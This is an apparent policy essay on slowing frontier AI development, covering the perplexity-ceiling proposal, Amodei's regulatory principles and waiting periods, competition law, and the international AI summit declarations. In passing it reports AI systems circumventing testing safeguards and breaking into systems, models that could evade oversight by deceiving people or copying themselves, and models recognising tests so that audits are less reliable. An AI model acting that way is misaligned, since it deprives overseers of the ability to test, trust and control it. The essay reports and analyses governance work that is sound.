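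The Seoul text is the most demanding of the three on paper because it sets out when a company should not build a model. The accord commits companies to less, but outsiders can more easily verify the steps it contains. The accord would be stronger if the companies used their regular meetings to agree on thresholds, since an auditor could then check each model against a limit that the company had not set alone.

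### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

A company could meet every one of these commitments and still train more capable models as fast as it can build data centres. During 2026, people in the industry began asking for a way to limit that speed too. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate the leading developers and slow them when necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, 2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had called for the option of a pause.

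In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on mechanisms that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Inc. Russia reports that the letter had 1,178 signatories and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

The signatories of the 2026 letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown, unlike the people behind a well-known 2023 letter, who wanted a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman criticised the 2023 letter for not explaining exactly where a pause was needed. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the 2026 letter, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate".

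The policy analyst Samuel Hammond explained why even a pace like that might need a limit. While people did most of the research, human delays left gaps between new models that researchers could use to test each model and prepare for the next. If AI systems do all the research, these gaps could disappear, so Hammond wanted developers to create artificial ones. He extended a straight line through past release dates to predict roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027, though he doubted whether daily releases would make sense. That date looks much too early, because the leading companies' releases were still weeks apart in the autumn, but his argument about the gaps does not depend on it.

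Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, went further and argued that developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma. In his view, the danger is now so great that a company is better off stopping even if no other does, and its stopping makes it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz did not yet agree in August but had become less sure of his view. The disagreement is partly about how likely a catastrophe is, because a company that expects one has much less to gain from carrying on, as in the payoff tables of the race models.

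Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and signed the letter, thought it was somewhat vague about how to use the extra time. He wanted the time spent on interpretability research, outside audits and detailed investigations of incidents.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that a slowdown would be worthwhile only if companies used it to operate more carefully and to improve alignment, interpretability and testing. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

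An Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with other states, above all China, while keeping their restrictions on chip exports. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his warning that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will require government support.

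A common limit could consist of checkpoints. When a model reached an agreed level of capability, its developer would have to show that it had certain safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. The speed of progress would then depend on how quickly developers could produce that evidence.

Altman and Musk both endorsed the essay, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Neither committed a company to a limit on progress in his reply, and Anthropic did not commit itself to one either. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, as thezvi points out, that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

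In the second part of the essay, on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation and set out five principles for it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* goes through them one by one:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a new frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also report serious incidents.
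2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them, under a system similar to bank supervision.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successor.
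5. **Pacing by capability.** Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei prefers the fifth principle to a cap on computing power. Computing power is easier to measure, but better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same number of chips, so a cap would restrain progress less over time. A capability threshold avoids this problem but requires someone to decide how to measure capability. Amodei would leave that to a qualified agency and gives no values for the threshold.

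He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed the safety rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both points in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. His main doubt is that the second principle, a requirement to test models, would change little unless a bad result has consequences, because the major developers already test their models and use outside testers. The regulators' power to block a model could provide those consequences, but only if the law defines unacceptable risk clearly enough for them to use it.

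Amodei does not think joint pledges are enough. He also writes in the November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's speed limit is aimed at full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. A developer that finished a frontier model much more capable than its earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to advance the next generation. A qualified agency could extend the wait. In the meantime, the developer could use the new model for safety work, and people would have time to study it before it influenced its successor's design.

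The effect of a wait depends on how fast the cycle already runs. Suppose a developer always uses its newest model to build the next one, takes a fixed number of days to build each model, and does no work on the next model during the wait.

| Days needed to build a model | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
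| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait cuts the number of generations by less than half in the slow case and by 90% in the fast case. The rule would therefore slow developers relatively little while people still do most of the work, and would slow them most in the runaway case that worries Amodei. The real effect would be smaller than in the table because researchers and older models could keep preparing the next generation during the wait.

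Anthropic is trying out a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that sets a new high in capability, it will not use that model for research meant to improve the next generation. During that time, it will use the model for security and safety research if it has confirmed the model is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei calls his company's voluntary measures, including the six-week delay of pretraining, experiments rather than permanent commitments.

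Both versions depend on distinctions that a company under pressure could blur. A tool that finds errors in training data may improve both alignment and capability, so a developer could describe much of its work as safety research. It could also divide one large advance into several small ones, none of which counted as "much more capable". Because Anthropic's 14 days begin when training ends, a similar law would have to specify whether a developer may use an unfinished model for research. An embedded evaluator could help with all three problems by checking what the new model was doing.

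### Perplexity as a common measure

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a number on which developers could base a shared limit. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step assigns a probability to every possible next token. The test uses text that the model did not see in training. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

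log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

For example, suppose a model gave the four correct tokens in a short passage probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Its log-perplexity is (0.11 + 0.69 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 4, or about 0.95. A lower number means better predictions, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0.

Perplexity itself is the base of the logarithm raised to this power. Pachocki treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which researchers normally calculate with natural logarithms, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) defines perplexity with the matching exponential function. OpenAI's figures are therefore probably natural logarithms. GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 then corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.99, or 2.69, as if the model were choosing at each step between 2.69 equally likely tokens. A recent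 model's score of about 0.76 corresponds to 2.14. (With base 2, the results would be 1.99 and 1.69.)

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| The range Pachocki is worried about | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

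Pachocki associates these small differences with large changes in what models can do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning productively. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became much stronger in cybersecurity and mathematics, and the model at 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. He expects more major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also expects models in that range to recognise tests more often, which would make alignment audits less reliable.

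He thinks the next sudden advance could come in AI research. As early as 2027, models might find a series of fundamental improvements to pretraining, as they recently did with mathematical results, and safety research probably wouldn't keep up. A limit based on perplexity would apply regardless of how much of the research AI had done. Amodei's waiting period restricts how a developer uses its new model to build the next one, while Pachocki's limit would restrict how capable the next model can be.

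### How a shared ceiling would work

Pachocki wants the industry to agree on a first limit and on what developers must achieve before they go past it. Since stronger models have lower scores, a ceiling on capability would be a minimum score. If developers agreed on 0.72, a company whose best model scored 0.76 could build stronger models until one scored 0.72, but would then have to wait until the industry reached a concrete safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. After that, developers would set a new limit and a new milestone.

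A developer can estimate a score of this kind before building the model, which is a practical advantage over most tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs, according to the model's technical report. Developers could therefore refuse to start a run that they expected to cross the limit.

The scores could also help companies trust one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, hidden progress makes it harder for both to hold back. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's scores would show competitors where the company stood. Microsoft responded by publishing a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, compared it to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Altman suggested that the companies discuss perplexity under the accord's clause on common standards. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI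 Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. No company has yet agreed to stop at any score.

### Weaknesses of the measure

OpenAI's figures are based on how well models predict its internal code. Code is a reasonable test for recent models, but Pachocki admits that it is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned mostly from other kinds of text. Another developer's model might predict OpenAI's code badly and still be just as capable. A company could even appear to stay within the limit by choosing training data that made its model worse at the test and better at everything else. Sharing the test data would make scores easier to compare, but companies could then train on it.

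Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while another divides it into 200 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.0. The two models have predicted the whole file equally well, because 250 × 0.8 and 200 × 1.0 both equal 200, even though the first has a lower log-perplexity. Suleyman therefore suggested measuring bits per byte, which converts the total to bits and divides it by the size of the file. Both models then score 0.29. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because both divide text into tokens in the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use the test data.

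The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that perplexity measures only pretraining. As Pachocki acknowledges, teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that on OpenAI's own graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A ceiling just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki's proposal includes "other measurements" alongside perplexity, and the limit would need at least one that captures reasoning.

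*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity isn't always more accurate. If two models answer questions with two options each, one might always give the right answer a probability of 0.6, so it always chooses correctly and has a log-perplexity of 0.51. The other might give the right answer a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.4 the tenth time. It is wrong on 10% of the questions, yet its log-perplexity is only 0.10, because its confidence on the other questions outweighs the mistake. Such reversals may be less common when perplexity is averaged over large amounts of text, but small differences between models still deserve little weight.

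Mowshowitz also questions whether better prediction caused the jump in mathematics, since many parts of OpenAI's systems were improving at the same time. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's method of measuring the scores may explain part of the graph's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits the test data is limited. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so developers could agree on a limit of 0.72 and find that the dangerous ability had appeared at 0.74.

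Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless considers perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits on. It seems more useful as one of several warning signs than as the only limit. Even if scores can't be compared between companies, they would show how fast each company's own models are improving. Anthropic has not published its scores, and Mowshowitz suggests that the securities rules that apply after its share listing may discourage it from doing so until at least 14 December.

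### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published "People must remain in control of the future". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises the two principles they proposed for shared standards. The first is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The second is that there should be limits on how far AI surpasses human intelligence, which society could relax as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

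The second idea goes further than Amodei's principles. Under his proposals, a developer that kept proving its models safe could keep making them more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding, so they would limit it too. Altman called this a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The most important missing detail is how to measure a model's distance from human understanding. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, but skill at predicting code does not show how well a person can understand or supervise the model.

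Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold mainly on whether people can monitor the model. They complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes at length from their statement, which presents shared standards as a way to keep careful companies from falling behind. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

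### Competition law

Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint slowdown looks much like such an agreement. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output, without weighing their benefits, but examine most others more fully. A shared ceiling on capability or a common waiting period would restrict what each company could offer customers, and nobody can be sure how a court would classify it.

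A safety motive might not protect a joint pledge from antitrust law. In a 1978 US Supreme Court case, a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and judges could not make an exception whenever an industry thought competition dangerous. European competition law can also apply to agreements that concern only technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required.

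Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could normally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. By the same reasoning, developers could probably warn each other about a new jailbreak or publish a way to contain agents. Common tests would usually be defensible too, if they were open to every developer and were not used to exclude newcomers. It would be much riskier for companies to discuss when each plans to train or release its next model.

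Altman raised this problem in a podcast soon after the Hugging Face incident, saying that the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that did not look like collusion or let the largest developers use regulation to close the market to others. Amodei suggested that governments take part in the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. The White House has since encouraged the six signatories of its accord to meet and set standards, but a voluntary accord cannot suspend antitrust law. A promise by officials not to prosecute would not remove the risk either, because private parties who win an American antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

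Hammond proposes using section 708 of the Defense Production Act. This provision allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. Under Hammond's proposal, developers could use such an agreement to share safety practices, pay for independent evaluations and enforce agreed delays. This could be faster than passing a new law, but it would protect only against American antitrust claims and cover only the companies that chose to join.

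Legislation of the kind Amodei proposes would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same legal limit do not need to make a deal with one another. Without an exemption or a law, each developer can still delay its own models or publish its own scores, as long as it decides alone.

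## How governments agree on joint statements

Governments can agree on limits for AI without breaking competition law. They usually begin with a joint statement, because officials can draft one in weeks and leaders can sign it without asking their parliaments. The signatories describe a problem and say what they intend to do about it, but they take on no legal duty. Four AI summits between 2023 and early 2026 ended with such statements, and two smaller groups of governments issued their own in the autumn of 2026.

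### From invitation to signature

The government hosting a summit chooses the guests and the subject. Britain held the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models, and it invited China. France co-hosted the third with India, in Paris in February 2025, and gave much more of the programme to investment and public benefits.

The host's officials then send a draft to the other governments, whose negotiators propose changes. In UN talks, disputed words stay in brackets until one side gives way. When time is short, the chair may use a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless somebody objects before a deadline. A government that dislikes a promise can ask for a weaker verb instead of asking for its deletion, so that a promise to "establish" a body becomes a promise to "explore" one. The Norwegian political scientist Arild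 Underdal called the result the law of the least ambitious programme, meaning that if everyone must agree, the text can promise only as much as the least willing participant will accept.

In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, was promoting a statement that asks UN members only to "explore creating an international institution". DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that he personally wanted a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But he thought the options should stay open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved.

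A host can also publish a stronger text with fewer signatories and let others sign later, as the organisers of both autumn statements did. A statement may assign the promised work to a named body with a deadline, or leave it to the next summit. The next host can choose a different subject, so work that no permanent body has taken on may lapse.

### The scientific reports

Governments negotiate more easily when they start from the same account of the facts. At Bletchley they agreed to convene a global expert panel inspired by the UN's climate panel, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. That effort became the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit of May 2024, followed by the first full edition in January 2025 and the second edition in February 2026.

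About a hundred experts contribute. They summarise what researchers know about the abilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to manage them, but make no policy recommendations. They sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society as a whole. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be useless, while one that waits for proof may act too late.

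The AI report is only partly similar to the climate panel's reports. Governments approve the summaries of the climate reports line by line, which is slow but makes it harder for them to disown the findings later. The AI report's content does not need government approval, so the report can be finished faster and can include conclusions that some governments would have struck out, but no government has to accept its findings.

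The UN has a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its mandate goes back to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report every year to a new UN dialogue on AI governance. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to a UN timeline, the panel warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm".

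The two groups assess much of the same research, so their agreement does not count as two independent findings. The UN panel mainly adds representation. Its experts come from every region, and every UN member can take part in the dialogue that receives its reports. Governments that suspect AI safety is a rich countries' project may trust the panel more easily.

Summits don't have to discuss either report. The first full edition of Bengio's report came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit. The organisers relegated discussion of it to a back room, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute.

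### Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Risks named | Promised action | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Serious, even catastrophic harm from frontier models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Build a shared scientific understanding and develop national policies that fit the risks | Safety |
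| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU. China joined neither text | Help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight | Link national safety institutes and work towards shared risk thresholds | Safety, innovation and inclusion together |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional bodies, including China but not the United States or Britain | Concentrated markets, energy use, false information | Monitor AI's use of energy and support a UN dialogue on governance | Access and sustainability |
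| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Few specific dangers | Voluntary projects for sharing tools and expertise | Access and development |

Governments ranked innovation and inclusion alongside safety as early as the Seoul summit. In a UK government press release, South Korea's science minister described all three as the goals that 27 countries and the EU had set for AI governance. But the ministers in Seoul were more specific about dangerous AI abilities than the Bletchley signatories had been.

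The Paris summit shifted the balance much further. In one paragraph of the French version of the statement, on the Gendarmerie nationale's website, the signatories praise the two earlier summits and agree that trust and safety must advance if economies are to benefit from AI. The more concrete results were about other matters. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris : 61 pays, sans les États-Unis, s'accorde pour une IA* mentions an observatory for AI's energy use, run by the International Energy Agency, and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI. RUSI's commentary describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organisations hastily arranged talks in hotels around the city on security threats and company safety frameworks.

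The organisers in New Delhi grouped their work into seven themes called chakras, including skills, science, access to computing power, and safe and trusted AI. *Dependance Day*, a paper by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, describes "AI for all" as the central promise of both the Paris and Delhi summits. The French safety newsletter cesiafr gave its verdict in the title *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* (seven chakras and zero constraint for AI). According to Digital Watch's summary, *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*, the French president told the summit that AI had become a field of strategic competition in the past year and that France and India had both chosen independence. Leaders who see AI mainly as a contest for independence have less reason to discuss limits.

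Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories tripled and the joint statements became vaguer about AI's dangers. Underdal's law predicts this, but the hosts also had different priorities, and four summits are too few to separate the two causes. The United States refused to endorse the Paris text but endorsed the New Delhi text a year later. Its delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so the United States evidently did not think the text amounted to governance.

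### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

The two governments refused the same text for nearly opposite reasons. The United States reportedly objected to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American research institute CSIS. Vice President J. D. Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. On this view, the text was too close to regulation, even though it contained no rules.

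Britain did not sign the Paris AI summit declaration. A spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, also quotes an official statement that Britain would join only initiatives in its national interest. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that the refusal could be read as a defence of what Britain had begun at Bletchley. Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with its stated concern about security. Refusing also aligned Britain with the new American administration, but the official explanations cannot show how much this influenced the decision.

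### What became of the shared thresholds

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work towards common thresholds for severe risk. Their examples were a model that significantly helps someone obtain chemical or biological weapons and a model that can evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. They hoped to discuss proposals by the Paris summit, nine months later.

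Neither the Paris text nor the New Delhi text contained thresholds. By September 2026, 28 months after Seoul, another group of governments wanted an institution to convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but did not specify any. Developers had meanwhile written their own thresholds, as the companies had promised in Seoul, so the only working definitions of unacceptable danger came from the companies that the governments wanted to oversee.

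The effort probably failed partly because the next host had other priorities, the American government changed in January 2025, and no institution had a formal duty to finish the work. The task is also hard. In 2026, Anthropic and METR could not agree on whether one company's models had crossed one of its own thresholds, even though METR had access to internal data.

Supporters of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, tried to revive the idea by asking governments to reach an enforceable agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. A red line is stricter than a threshold because it forbids an ability or use outright, while a threshold permits it with stronger safeguards. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on either red lines or thresholds.

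### The September call

Stubb and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The call came two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, and it refers to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and getting into real systems without permission. The signatories want AI to stay under human direction, oversight and control, but they do not ask developers to slow down.

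Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), though many reports gave the number as 22 countries. The official text has 22 names under it, but two are Finland's president and prime minister, and a third is Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the Commission. The other countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

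The leaders call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN members to build on existing bodies and explore the new institution, which would set standards, enable verification and convene states.

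The strongest word in the text, "mandatory," appears in the clause about companies. Only a government can require an unwilling company to test, and the 20 governments did not promise to pass a law.

Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. DCNews adds that Italy and Poland did not sign either. None of the main American or Chinese developers has its headquarters in a country that signed. The group still has some influence over them, because Germany, Spain and several other signatories belong to the EU, and developers must follow EU rules to sell there.

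*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that, the day after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Stubb argued that guardrails would be in the interest of both the United States and China, and he hoped to bring both into talks. It is less clear why France and Britain were absent. They may not have disagreed, since France put forward a text with much the same aims seven weeks later.

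### The Paris call of November

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 participants, some in person and others by video. They included the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* reported that nobody on the list of participants represented the EU.

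The meeting ended with the "Paris Call for AI Safety and Security". Executives of seven companies attended, but ten companies signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list published by the Canadian prime minister's office: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, including LawZero, which Bengio founded to develop safer AI. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and xAI is not on the list.

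Six states signed the Paris text: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France, the host, had already signed the September call. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as a supporter, but Japan is not on the list of signatories. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026). The UK government's summary of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), records that Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, but does not mention a signature.

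The Paris call has fewer governments behind it than the September call but goes into more detail.

| Subject | September call | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | 6 states, 10 companies and 4 civil society organisations |
| Testing | Independent tests before deployment, with enough access for the evaluators | A common framework for evaluating models and managing risk; non-sensitive results go into a public repository in a standard format |
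| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including loss of control; safe channels for whistleblowers |
| Shutting models down | No clause | Developers set up ways to interrupt their models |
| Liability | No clause | Governments clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders |
| New institution | UN members explore one | Signatories study a mechanism for cooperation |

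ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of these clauses. The tests will focus on loss of control and on malicious use, especially in cyberattacks and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Developers will publish their models' known abilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and strengthen their own internal oversight.

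The repository could be the most useful part. Developers now report on different tests in different formats, so readers can rarely compare two models. With standard reports in one place, an outsider could see that one company had tested for loss of control and another had not. But somebody has to decide which results are sensitive, and a company judging its own model could leave out the most important ones.

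The accounts differ slightly on shutdown. ABC Color describes a promise to have a mechanism for interrupting a model, and BetaKit describes a promise to use it when something goes wrong. The second promise matters more. Before the July break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run that had set off an alarm, and on 20 September an automatic shutdown failed. A clause would have helped in both cases if it specified which events require a shutdown, how fast the shutdown must happen and how often the developer must test the mechanism.

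The French presidency presented the call as the first declaration in which AI companies commit to a coordinated international response. Companies had already made promises in Seoul, but in a document separate from the governments' texts. With both in one text, each side can point to the other's commitments. For example, a developer that opens its models to evaluators can ask when governments will clarify liability. However, Libnanews reports that the presidency's announcement included neither a timetable nor sanctions.

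### The UN dialogue and a new institution

The Assembly resolution that created the scientific panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments and others use it to exchange experience and discuss the panel's findings. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules for developers, and the resolution does not cover military uses of AI.

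UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the September proposal for a stronger institution. How hard it would be to create depends on which of the three proposed functions it would perform. The General Assembly can create a forum or an expert body by majority vote, just as it approved the scientific panel's members over American opposition. It could probably create a body that recommends standards the same way. Verification is harder because inspectors need the consent of the country where the developers and their data centres are. The IAEA, for example, was created by a treaty and inspects nuclear material under agreements with individual states. The Security Council can bind UN members, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

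For this reason, some of the governments involved are looking beyond the UN. Støre would like the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the larger G20 to take up the subject because they are more focused. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for a global "technology stability" body, as CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board is not based on a treaty. It coordinates standards for banks and other financial firms, which national regulators then put into law. It can therefore work without its own inspectors as long as the important regulators cooperate.

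At their summit in Évian in June 2026, G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, and discussed sharing information about AI incidents. But according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers, which officials had updated only a month earlier. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it normally works by consensus, so either can block a text. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants AI at the top of the agenda.

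Carney considers the next six months essential for finding out whether the leading AI powers can agree on safety measures, according to ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026). He spoke on 2 December, a day after Canada confirmed that intruders, apparently helped by AI tools, had stolen information from government networks, including those of the defence and foreign ministries. Carney acknowledged that the American government takes a different view, but noted that OpenAI and Anthropic support such initiatives.

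### Whether declarations change anything

Critics can point to the Seoul thresholds, which disappeared without any government having to explain why. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris call, but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." A Deccan Herald column, *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, made a similar case after the 2025 summit, comparing AI to cars, where seat belts became mandatory only after thousands of deaths. A declaration may even delay a law if it lets a government appear to have acted.

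The signatures are also weak evidence of influence. Governments sign texts that describe what they already intend to do, and those that would have to change most can decline to sign. Most of the countries that signed the September call have no frontier developer to restrain, so they had the least to change.

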